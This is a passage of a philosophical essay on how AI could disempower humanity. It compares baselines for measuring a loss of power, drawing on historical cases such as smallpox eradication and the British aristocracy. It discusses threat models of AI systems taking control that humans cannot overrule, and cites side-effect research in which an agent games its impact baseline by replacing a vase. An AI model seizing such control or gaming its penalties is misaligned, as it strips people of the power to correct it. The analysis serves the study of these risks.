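Farming is an easy case for the sceptic because it spread before anyone could have organised a response. Modern campaigns are a harder case, because people in many countries set out to change something and succeeded. Judging whether humanity itself acted in these cases is easier with an account of when a group acts.

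The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an agent needs representations of how things are, goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both together. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group. Holding a vote is not always enough, because majority votes can leave a group with inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent.

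Suppose three equally large blocs of countries vote on whether a chemical is harmful, whether the world should ban it if it is harmful, and whether the world should ban it. The first bloc votes yes each time. The second thinks the chemical is harmful but too useful to ban. The third would ban a harmful chemical but doubts that this one is harmful. So two blocs say the chemical is harmful, two say the world should ban it if it is, and two vote against a ban. To act as an agent, the blocs need a procedure that makes their collective judgments consistent.

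The World Health Organization (WHO) had such procedures when it took on smallpox. Its assembly of member governments adopted eradication as a goal in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, and in 1966 it funded a more intensive campaign by a margin of two votes. Health workers traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. The WHO fits List and Pettit's account well. A few different votes could have stopped or delayed the campaign, so the governments had effective control over it. Most of humanity took no part in the decision, and in parts of South Asia vaccinators used force on people who refused.

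Smallpox eradication may have been an easy case, because no country gained an advantage over its rivals by keeping the disease. Competition was a greater obstacle to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but they were profitable and used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out of the treaty could have kept selling them, so the treaty restricted trade with non-members. Every UN member state eventually joined, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers has fallen by about 99%.

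Assadi cites the CFC campaign as an example of successful coordination without a central authority. The treaty's members also come close to being a group agent. They share a common goal and have expert panels to assess the evidence. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can tighten existing limits for everyone, even those who voted against. Still, companies soon found substitutes for CFCs, so giving them up was fairly cheap. It would be much harder to get countries to give up a technology on which their wealth or security depended.

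The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Two governments, in Washington and Moscow, made nearly all of that reduction, negotiating limits and retiring weapons for their own reasons. Billions of people benefited from the cuts without having any power over them. The two governments did not form a lasting agent with shared goals, and New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026. Such agreements are fragile, Assadi explains, because there is currently no way to extract a binding commitment from a sovereign state.

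The actors in these three cases were the WHO, the members of a treaty, and two rival governments. The first two groups included nearly every government, which is perhaps as close as humanity has come to acting as one. Each effort dealt with a particular danger over a few decades. None set a direction for civilisation, so they do not refute the second premise, which is about centuries.

### Degrees of control, vetoes and human decision-makers

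The first premise is easier to attack, because it treats control as something a group either has or lacks. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) list much the same obstacles as the sceptic does, namely that people understand little about long-run effects, mostly care about the short run, and struggle to coordinate. But they treat these obstacles as matters of degree. People have some foresight, some concern for the distant future and some ability to work together, as the framing of the US constitution and the campaign to abolish slavery show. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D add that such efforts owe their success only partly to the people behind them, and that all of them have had important unexpected consequences. Even so, just as Hanson's swimmer would be worse off if someone tied her hands, a group with a little control can lose it and be worse off.

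People can also exercise control by stopping or correcting things. Those who could never agree on where civilisation should go may still agree that something has to stop, and this takes less foresight because they can wait until the harm is visible. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase those down too. Correction has limits. Once farming had produced more people than foraging could feed, going back would have meant mass starvation. But the power to correct is control in the sense that matters here, since people change what happens by deciding differently. AI rule would remove that power, because no human could overrule the systems.

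A third reply is that human beings have so far made all the decisions that shaped history, even though humanity has never decided anything as a group. Agriculture, for example, came about through the separate choices of families that planted fields and bands that moved away, without any council deciding on it. If AI systems made such choices instead, humans taken together would lose influence over the course of civilisation, which is all that humanity-wide disempowerment, as defined earlier, requires. The protections that Kulveit and colleagues expect to erode, such as the economy's need for workers and customers, have also worked without anyone directing the whole system.

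This last reply makes the loss less serious than the phrase "losing control" suggests. Stone Age foragers made every decision in their world, yet their decisions led to a way of life that Assadi thinks most of them would have rejected. Being the only decision-makers is most valuable when their separate decisions tend to produce something people want.

### The Choice Transition

The fourth premise, that nobody can lose what they never had, does not account for lost opportunities. A student who misses her final exam loses the chance of a degree she never held. One reply to Garfinkel argued that misaligned AI might similarly deprive humanity of its potential to control the future, which requires only that the potential exists. Another commenter proposed a stronger version, in which AI will take control one way or another, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last opportunity. Garfinkel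 had noted that missing the opportunity is bad only if the people who took it would choose a better future than the one that would arrive by default.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D describe what taking control of history would involve. For most of history, the forces that shaped the world operated without foresight of what would follow them. Biological evolution produced culture without having it as a goal, and early people spread customs without seeing the larger pattern. Those steering deliberately could instead anticipate new forces and decide which to allow. The Choice Transition is the shift to a world in which deliberate steering has enough influence to keep that influence, perhaps forever. It requires an agent or coalition that has enough power, understands how new forces emerge, cares about the long run and can coordinate.

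A liberal democracy could make the transition without a single ruler if its electorate were sufficiently well informed and people could agree to head off developments that nobody wanted. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think that some agent is very likely to make the transition eventually, though they allow that the world might always be too complex for anyone to foresee well enough. AI could help people by improving their predictions and negotiating on their behalf. It could also intensify competition until there was little room to steer events deliberately, or AI systems could end up doing the steering, with or without human consent. Humanity would then lose the chance to gain a kind of control it has never had.

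Gaining collective control over history would bring a problem that C. S. Lewis raised in *The Abolition of Man*, which *The Choice Transition* quotes. Each generation has power over the next, but so far every generation has limited its predecessors' power by changing what it inherited and rebelling against it. If one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, Lewis wrote, everyone born later would be "the patients of that power". They would be weaker than their ancestors, however wonderful their machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines.

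The technology that Assadi thinks might let humanity choose its future would also let a single generation choose it. He imagines AI systems that preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely and that someone can reset to an earlier state if the systems' goals drift. The people who set those goals would have more control over history than anyone has ever had. If their great-grandchildren wanted to change the goals, the systems might treat the request as drift. They could hand control on to later generations, but Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think this unlikely, because control is useful for almost any goal.

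## The baselines against which a loss of power is measured

Suppose AI systems hold a civilisation to goals that one generation chose. Whether that generation's great-grandchildren have lost power depends on what their power is compared with. They have as much say as their parents had, but less than they would have had if nobody had fixed the goals, and perhaps less than any generation ought to have.

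A loss of power can be measured against what people have now (the status quo baseline), what they would have had otherwise (the counterfactual baseline), or what they ought to have (the entitlement baseline).

The three baselines can give different results for the same person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has 10 units of influence today and would have 6 in a future with AI. In a future without AI she would have 4, perhaps because her country's democracy is already decaying, and she is entitled to 8. With AI, she loses 4 compared with the status quo (6 − 10), gains 2 compared with the counterfactual (6 − 4), and falls 2 short of her entitlement (6 − 8). Two people could agree on all four numbers and still disagree about whether AI disempowers her, because they use different baselines.

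Philosophers have studied these comparisons mostly in work on harm and coercion. Their conclusions do not automatically apply to losses of power, because harm concerns how well off someone is, and a person can be better off for losing influence. But the comparisons have the same structure and most of the same difficulties.

### The status quo

The simplest test of harm compares a person's condition before and after an event. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, defends a version of this test, on which a person is harmed only if something makes one of her interests worse than it was. He discusses a 1927 American court case in which two separate fires joined and burned down a house that either could have destroyed alone. Whoever set one of the fires surely harmed the owner. We can explain why by comparing the house before and after, without guessing what would have happened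 otherwise.

The comparison can mislead when something else is changing at the same time. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a patient whose doctor gives her a treatment that slows a worsening disease. She is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment helped her. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors constant. The woman in the worked example is in a similar position. Her influence falls from 10 to 6, but it would have fallen to 4 without AI, so it would be a mistake to infer that AI caused the loss.

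The status quo baseline also takes no account of how people came by their power. If AI helped the subjects of a police state organise in secret, the secret police would lose power, and measured against this baseline, their loss would count just as a voter's would. The decline of the aristocracy was a loss in the same sense.

People who never had power present the opposite difficulty, since they have none to lose. Perry acknowledges a similar problem with harm. If someone injures a woman before she conceives, and her child is born with one arm as a result, the child seems to have suffered harm but never had a second arm to lose. Perry tentatively suggests that the child lost a natural potential to develop two arms, but concedes that this comes close to asking what would otherwise have happened.

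But even people without a vote may have something to lose. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described a model whom kidnappers keep from entering the Miss America pageant, which she would have won. He held that she was no worse off than before. Perry replies that she had the option of entering and lost it. A citizen of an autocracy may likewise have the option to emigrate, or to join a crowd too large for the police to arrest. If AI surveillance removes those options, she has lost power even compared with today.

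### The counterfactual

Feinberg's test for harm was whether a person's interests are in a worse condition than they would have been if the other party had not acted as he did. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls this kind of comparison the most widely accepted definition of harm. Bales likewise describes disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of "whatever influence we would otherwise have".

"Otherwise" can refer to many alternatives to the AI future. Suppose the woman would have 4 without AI, 7 if governments had slowed AI down until voters and workers could adapt, and 3 if a hostile state had developed it first. Compared with these alternatives, her 6 in the AI future is a gain of 2, a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, respectively. *Counterfactual harm* recommends comparing with a specific default action or policy, which makes the choice of baseline explicit but leaves open which default to use.

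*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that a judgment of harm can depend on which alternatives are considered. In one example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the system only two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. An AI company reasons like the manufacturer if it argues that a less careful rival would have built the same system. Its critics reason like Bob if they reply that all the companies could have agreed to wait. Their complaint depends on whether such an agreement was possible, as Bob's depends on whether he drives well enough to have avoided the obstacle.

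Counterfactual comparisons also go wrong when a second cause would have produced the same harm if the first had not, which philosophers call pre-emption. Perry changes the story of the two fires so that only one burns the house. The second would have arrived at the same moment if the first had not used up the second fire's fuel. The owner is then no worse off than he would have been without the first fire, so on Feinberg's test whoever set it did no harm. Two AI companies could use the same excuse if each would have automated an industry had the other held back. By that test, neither company reduced the workers' leverage, even though the workers lost all of it.

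Beckers and colleagues answer with a more careful test of causation. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him that would have killed him anyway. Under their test, we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. Batman would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the second company did not automate the industry, the first company caused the workers' loss. Another remedy is to assess the companies together, since the workers would have kept their leverage if neither had acted. When we ask whether AI as a whole disempowers people, pre-emption is therefore a problem only if something other than AI would have taken their influence anyway.

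Sometimes what would otherwise have happened is too bad to serve as a baseline. Immerman discusses a man who, thanks to anger management, chokes someone instead of dismembering him. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, but the choking still harms him. Immerman therefore proposes asking how the victim would have fared if the attacker had done nothing to him. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this proposal fails when someone does several things at once. A large AI company might cure diseases, replace workers and lobby governments in the same week, and it would be hard to say which of these actions the baseline should leave out.

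Some people would also not exist in the alternative scenario. AI changes where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or so nearly everyone alive may owe their existence to it. Someone born in 2150 with an influence of 6 cannot complain that she would otherwise have had 9, because she would otherwise never have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* ranks this puzzle among the most challenging in population ethics. It affects claims about individuals more than claims about humanity, which would probably exist either way, with different members.

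### Entitlement

The philosopher Robert Nozick needed a baseline to tell threats from offers. Carrying out a threat would make someone worse off than the baseline, while carrying out an offer would not. In a 1969 essay he described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events" and gave a case where that phrase is ambiguous. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing.

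The slave owner's proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat. The case is important because the status quo and the counterfactual both wrongly classify the proposal as an offer. The slave expects a beating whether we look at his past or at what would happen if his owner said nothing.

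Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, relies mainly on a moral baseline, by which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. Suppose the owners of all advanced AI promise everyone else an income in exchange for giving up the vote. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on whether people were already entitled to both the income and the vote.

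Measuring a loss of power against the entitlement baseline first requires a theory of fair shares. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman observes that Nozick set his baseline by prior rights alone, while others would also consider what maximises utility. Under owner rule, someone who believes the thousand owners are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly may find no shortfall, while someone who believes everyone should have an equal say will find a very large one.

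Kiener also reports the objection that moralised definitions of coercion are circular. A moralised definition of disempowerment could be circular too. If "disempowered" means having less power than one ought to have, then calling people disempowered cannot explain why they ought to have more.

### Baselines in research on AI side effects

AI researchers ran into similar problems when they tried to keep AI systems from doing damage that their designers had not thought to forbid. One method subtracts a penalty from the system's reward for moving the world away from a baseline:

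reward = task reward − β × (distance from the baseline)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The starting state baseline, a version of the status quo, is the world as it was when the system began work. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a system that avoids irreversible changes takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects this baseline because the resulting stagnation seems undesirable in the real world.

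The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the system had never done anything. In one example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the system earns a reward for taking it off. After collecting the reward, the system puts the vase back to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action. This removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt, but it can miss delayed effects. If a system places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by simulating the future from both worlds and comparing the results.

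A baseline that keeps moving could hide a gradual loss of power. If people lost 2% of their remaining influence every year for 50 years, they would have about 36% of it left, but someone who compared each year only with the one before would never see a loss of more than 2%.

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated worlds for testing side effects, small changes can have large and unpredictable consequences, so no single world shows what would have happened if the system had done nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* therefore compares the system's results with a range of worlds in which it did nothing. The worked example should also use a range, since nobody knows that the woman would have exactly 4 without AI.

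Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, showed that inaction is not always safe. A system driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. They also described a system that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the system when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Lindner and colleagues called for a new baseline, but the stepwise one remained in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because doing nothing then incurs no penalty and the system is penalized only once for each effect.

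None of these baselines includes what people are entitled to. Lindner and colleagues explain that penalising change assumes the world is already arranged to suit human preferences. That assumption is reasonable for vases in a living room, but in an autocracy the penalty would make an AI system avoid disturbing the autocrat's hold on power.

More recent research applies baselines to people's power itself. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an AI assistant that helps one user while a bystander pursues her own goals nearby. They measured the bystander's empowerment by how much her actions affect what happens a few steps later. Her disempowerment is her empowerment with a reference assistant minus her empowerment with the trained one. Their reference assistant acts at random. They tried four sets of assistant abilities and two training objectives,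 and tested each set of abilities in 100 layouts. Depending on the combination, the trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place and was trained to infer and serve the user's goals.

In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves it there because moving it would not help the user. The bystander is no worse off than at the start, or than she would have been if the assistant had done nothing. She still counts as disempowered, presumably because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed her. This is the right answer for a strange reason, since random behaviour is a poor standard for what anyone owes her.

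*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems should try to raise a measure of total human power, rather than avoid departures from a baseline. It concedes that such a system might move power from some people to others. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes baselines that measure how much a system has changed from those that serve as a standard for its performance. One such standard is how well a system would do if it always left decisions to a human. A loss of power, which is a change, similarly differs from a shortfall, which is a failure to meet a standard.

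### The baselines applied to the test cases

To fill in the table, we have to choose a counterfactual and an entitlement. We use a future without advanced AI as the counterfactual and an equal say that has some effect as the entitlement.

| Case | Status quo | Counterfactual | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | Nearly everyone loses influence | A loss for most, unless power would have concentrated anyway | A large shortfall for all but the owners |
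| Paper control | A loss where votes now change things | A loss where votes would have kept their effect | A shortfall, even though votes are equal |
| Shrinking share | Ten times the power-to, 1% of the resources | Probably more power-to, but a smaller share | Depends on how much say 1% of resources buys |
| AI rule | Humanity loses the influence it has | A loss, unless humans would have lost their influence anyway | A shortfall for everyone |
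| Citizen of an autocracy under AI rule | Little or no loss of political influence | A loss if the regime would have fallen | A shortfall both before and after |

AI rule looks less like a loss to someone who expects competition to decide the future regardless, as competition does in Assadi's evolutionary futures.

The autocracy shows most clearly what each baseline leaves out. Suppose the citizen's influence is 1 today and would still be 1 under AI rule. Without AI it would have been 5, because the regime was about to fall, and she is entitled to 8. Under AI rule she loses nothing compared with the status quo, loses 4 compared with the counterfactual, and is 7 short of her entitlement. But she is already 7 short today, so the entitlement baseline alone does not measure AI's effect on her. That effect is the difference between her shortfall under AI rule, which is 7, and her shortfall in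 the future without AI, which would have been 3. The difference is 4, the same as her counterfactual loss.

### Which disputes are about baselines

The choice of baseline can vary with the purpose. Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the choice depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. Perry defines harm by comparing before and after, but thinks courts should often set compensation by what would otherwise have happened. A government deciding whether to permit an AI system needs the counterfactual baseline to know what its decision would change. A government writing a constitution also needs a view about what citizens are entitled to.

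Some disputes about disempowerment disappear once both sides state their baseline. One person says AI will empower people because they will be able to do far more than today, and another says it will disempower them because they will have less than the equal say they deserve in how it develops. The two may agree about everything that will happen. Beckers and colleagues suspect that the argument over whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia also comes partly from a difference in baselines. Similarly, a sceptic may say that humanity cannot lose control it never had, and someone else may reply that humanity could lose its chance of gaining control. Both can be right, because the sceptic is comparing the AI future with the past and the other person is comparing it with another possible future.

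Other disputes remain after everyone has agreed on a baseline. In the worked example, people who disagree about the 6 are making different predictions about the AI future, such as whether competition will force owners to give up control to their AI systems. Disagreements about the 4 concern how the world would have gone without AI, which nobody will ever observe, and disagreements about the 8 concern justice. People may also disagree about what the scale measures, since someone's power-to can rise while her share of all resources falls. Even if they agree on all of this, they may disagree about whether a loss is bad, since most people would welcome some losses of power, such as that of the secret police.

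## Absolute power and relative power

In the shrinking share case, people's absolute power (what they can bring about) rises tenfold, while their relative power (their share of all agents' influence) collapses. Whether they are disempowered depends partly on which of the things people want from power come from absolute power and which come from relative power.

### Whether power can grow for everyone

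In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills argued that the heads of the largest corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch made America's important decisions, while ordinary people had little say. Much like Weber, he understood power as prevailing over resistance. Talcott Parsons, reviewing the book, objected that Mills treated power as zero-sum, a fixed quantity that one group can gain only if another loses it.

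Parsons compared power to money. A bank lends out most of what people deposit, and since depositors and borrowers can then both spend, there is more money than before. This works as long as the depositors trust the bank. In the same way, citizens who trust a government to make binding decisions allow it to build railways or fight epidemics, which none of them could do alone. The total amount of power then grows, and everyone may have more of it.

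Anthony Giddens later replied that Parsons had lost sight of the people over whom governments exercise power. Mills accepted that the means of power had grown enormously, but complained that so few people controlled them. Parsons and Mills could both be right, because a country's capacity to act can grow while most citizens' share in directing it shrinks.

Bales asks whether power has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains it, another is disempowered. Domination has this dual nature because it requires someone to dominate, but power-to does not, as the example of the researcher who cures cancer showed. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal. This is a claim about power-to, so it does not follow that people would lose power. Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" because it would require measuring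 gains and losses on a common scale, and what one side gains may not be what the other side loses.

AI systems' power-to could still disadvantage people in two ways. The systems might take limited resources, where a larger share for them leaves less for people. They might also use their new abilities to change the world so that people have fewer options.

### Goods that depend on share

The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called some goods positional. Economic growth cannot give everyone more of them, because the supply is fixed or because their value depends on other people having less. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. Examples include quiet lakeside houses, top jobs and the degrees that lead to them.

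Health and knowledge depend mostly on absolute power. An antibiotic cures an infection whether or not the neighbours have the drug too, and a person who understands why the seasons change understands it just as well when an AI system understands it better. Exceptions include donor organs and trade secrets.

Bargaining power depends on what each side can do without the other. A worker who becomes twice as productive has little leverage if a machine will do her job for a tenth of her wage. A party that doubles its votes still loses if its rival started with the same number and tripled its own. A country that doubles its forces is in more danger than before if a hostile neighbour has multiplied its own by ten.

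People can become able to buy more of some things but less of others, such as land. Suppose that before AI, humans have 1 unit of income and, with no competitors, buy all the land for sale. Later they have 10 units and AI systems have 990. If humans and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on land, humans get 10/(10 + 990), or 1%, of the land for sale. They can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has stayed the same, but land costs a thousand times more. If AI systems spent a tenth of that fraction on land, humans would get about 9%. People who already own land could refuse to sell, so the danger is greatest for those who rent land or pay taxes on its value.

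People may also compete for a share. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines a society living on a basic income paid out of AI profits. If the total is fixed, people are like "a bunch of baby birds cheeping", because food for one means less for another. Each person then has a reason to oppose free speech or education that would help others argue for a larger share. Duvenaud concedes that people could also campaign together for a bigger total.

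### A formula for contests

Economists often model struggles over a single prize with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in a 1980 essay on competition for political favours. If one side commits resources x and the other commits y, the first side's chance of prevailing is:

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. At r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of resources counts as one ticket. Larger values magnify any advantage, and when r is very large, the side with more resources almost always wins.

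With human resources of 10 and AI resources of 990, the results are as follows.

| r | Human chance of prevailing | How much resources matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Not at all |
| 0.5 | About 9% | Less than in proportion |
| 1 | 1% | In proportion |
| 2 | About 0.01% | More than in proportion |

At r = 2, for example, humans with 10 units against 990 have a chance of 100/(100 + 980,100), the same as humans with 1 unit against 99. The tenfold rise in human resources does not improve their chance, because it depends only on the ratio between the two sides' resources.

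The formula suits contests in which two sides want the same indivisible thing and put everything they have into winning it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1989 that it fits best when the sides meet on open ground with good information. He thought the outcome depends more on the difference between the sides' resources than on their ratio when the weaker side can hide, or when the stronger side tires or gets distracted. Under a formula based on the difference, even a side that commits nothing has some chance of winning. Nobody can measure r for a conflict between humans and AI systems, because there has never been one.

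The calculation also treats the AI systems as a single opponent. Suppose instead that they are 99 rivals with 10 units each, all competing with humanity and with one another. Humanity is then one of 100 equal contestants, and its chance of winning is 1% whatever the value of r. At r = 2, this is about a hundred times its chance against a united opponent. Humans and AI systems may also have no reason to fight where they want different things or can trade.

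### The British aristocracy

A group's share of power has shrunk in a growing economy before. In the 1870s, according to The New York Review of Books, some 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. They also dominated Parliament and the cabinet. Over the next century, the families lost most of that political power, though many of their descendants stayed rich.

Major landowners lost their majority in British cabinets slowly. The history blog richardjohnbr (2008) counts 68 among the 103 men who held cabinet office between 1830 and 1868 (66%). A later post (richardjohnbr, 2011) counts 27 out of 49 for 1868 to 1886 (55%) and 49 out of 101 for 1886 to 1914 (49%). *The changing class and educational composition of the UK political elite* (Bukodi, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reviews an older study by Harold Laski, which found that commoners did not outnumber aristocrats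 in cabinets until the period from 1906 to 1916, more than seventy years after Parliament began extending the vote.

Hereditary peers lost their last reserved seats in the House of Lords on 29 April 2026. According to the House of Lords Library, 29 of the 85 who were members that March received life peerages that let them stay or return. Those 29 now sit by appointment and cannot pass their seats on to their children.

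Their wealth followed a different course. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) used probate records, which value what people leave when they die, and found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. This suggests that many families had moved money into other investments before farming slumped in the 1870s. Peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, in line with the falling share of wealth held by the rich in general.

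The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth was over £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found signs of a recovery from the 1980s, with estates returning to Victorian levels in real terms but not in relative terms. Duvenaud's claim that the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms is therefore right about the middle of the twentieth century but probably wrong about today. Probate records also omit wealth held in trusts, which peers may have used to avoid inheritance tax.

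Rich families more generally tended to stay rich. Clark and Cummins (2014) traced English families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that their wealth was still correlated after five generations.

The aristocrats' money and political control did not preserve their dominance. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that they should have been perfectly placed to buy up the industrial economy. But most of the growth came from factories, railways and other businesses that had barely existed before, and newcomers often built these up from a small loan by reinvesting their profits. Landowners were far better at judging the yield of a field than the prospects of a steelworks, and Beren expects human investors to have similar trouble judging businesses that AI systems create.

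### Whether human decline would be equally acceptable

Few people today regret that the aristocracy no longer dominates Britain. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that a peaceful decline in humanity's share of power could be acceptable for similar reasons. The aristocracy could lose influence without individual aristocrats becoming worse off, and industrialisation made most other people better off. AI systems may also have interests that deserve moral consideration. If they do, someone who gives no special weight to the human species should count AI systems' gains as well as humans' losses.

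Barnett had drawn a related distinction in a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He thought the paper's definition of disempowerment did not distinguish between outcomes that differ greatly in value. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but have a high standard of living, much as in the shrinking share case. Barnett considers that outcome acceptable and thinks it is more or less what AI will bring by default.

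The comparison leaves out two protections that aristocrats had. First, they lost power to other humans, who ran the courts, the police and Parliament under rules that protected the property of those in charge as well as the aristocrats'. A duke could still sue a trespasser after he lost the power to choose the local member of Parliament. Second, aristocrats could join the people who were replacing them. They bought shares, sat on company boards and married into industrial families, and their descendants could become bankers. Successful businessmen also received peerages. Humans and their descendants cannot become AI systems unless technology makes some kind of merger possible.

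Britain is also a favourable example. Beren notes that the aristocracy's decline was violent in many countries. Russian nobles lost their estates after the 1917 revolution, and many lost their lives. An argument from the aristocracy therefore has to explain why humanity's decline would resemble that of the British aristocracy rather than the Russian.

Even the British case only partly supports Barnett's moral argument. People approve of the aristocracy's decline largely because power passed to a much wider public with an equal claim to it. Whether AI systems would have such a claim depends on whether they have interests and on what they would do with their power.

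### Wealth shares under full automation

Wealth is already distributed very unequally among humans. The World Inequality Report 2026, by Thomas Piketty and other economists, estimates that the richest tenth of adults own about three-quarters of all personal wealth, and the poorest half about 2%. Since the 1990s, the largest fortunes have grown by about 8% a year, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorest half, so the poorest half have become richer in absolute terms while falling further behind the very rich.

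In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make the gap far wider. Until now, they say, labour and capital have needed each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate more equipment, each piece earns less and workers' wages rise. This has helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. If robots could do all the work, extra capital would stay useful without extra workers, and the share of income going to owners would approach 100%.

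Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, Trammell and Patel put it at well over 0.9. They expect shares to gain much more from automation than the ordinary houses that make up about half of poorer Americans' wealth. They suggest that the coefficient for income could reach, say, 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national coefficient for income on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

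In practice, the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so the gap could keep growing. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, one growing by 30% a year and the other by 25%. After 50 years, the slower-growing fortune has multiplied about 70,000 times, but its share of the families' combined wealth has fallen from a half to about an eighth.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses a milder prediction, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return. Each person's share of wealth would then stay the same as it is today, however fast the economy grew. People who own nothing now would have no way to catch up, since they could no longer earn money by working or by starting a business.

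In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The first claim depends on what people will want to buy. If they shifted spending towards things they wanted other humans to do, such as teaching or performing music, wages could remain a substantial part of income. Trammell and Patel accept this, but expect machines to offer alternatives that most customers find nearly as good.

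Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economists' arguments about AI often rest on unstated and possibly absurd assumptions. One very important assumption here is that humans will keep owning the capital. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* disputes it in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, citing Beren, and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

Beren argues that humans would have to capture all the new value to keep their share. Suppose that AI systems can own property and that 1% of what humans own passes to them in each round of investment, with nothing flowing back. After n rounds, the human share is 0.99^n, which falls below 1% after 459 rounds. If 10% passes to them each time, it takes 44 rounds. Human wealth could still grow throughout, provided the economy grew faster than the human share shrank. The calculation does not apply if the law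 prevents AI systems from owning anything, although humans who keep their company shares and their income may still lose control of the companies.

Trammell and Patel predict power concentration, in which humanity still owns everything but most people own almost nothing. Beren instead predicts a loss for humanity as a whole, including the people who were richest at the start.

### Whether a floor can survive without a share

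Someone who accepts a shrinking share might still want everyone to keep a minimum level of absolute power. In the shrinking share case, humans live very well on 1% of resources, and AI systems would give up little by leaving it to them. But people might not be able to defend that 1%.

Barnett argues that the law can protect people who have little relative power. Any single person today is far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people do not live in fear of being robbed by the rest of society. But laws can also protect only the strong. British settlers in Australia, for example, had firm property rights against one another while they took land from Aboriginal people.

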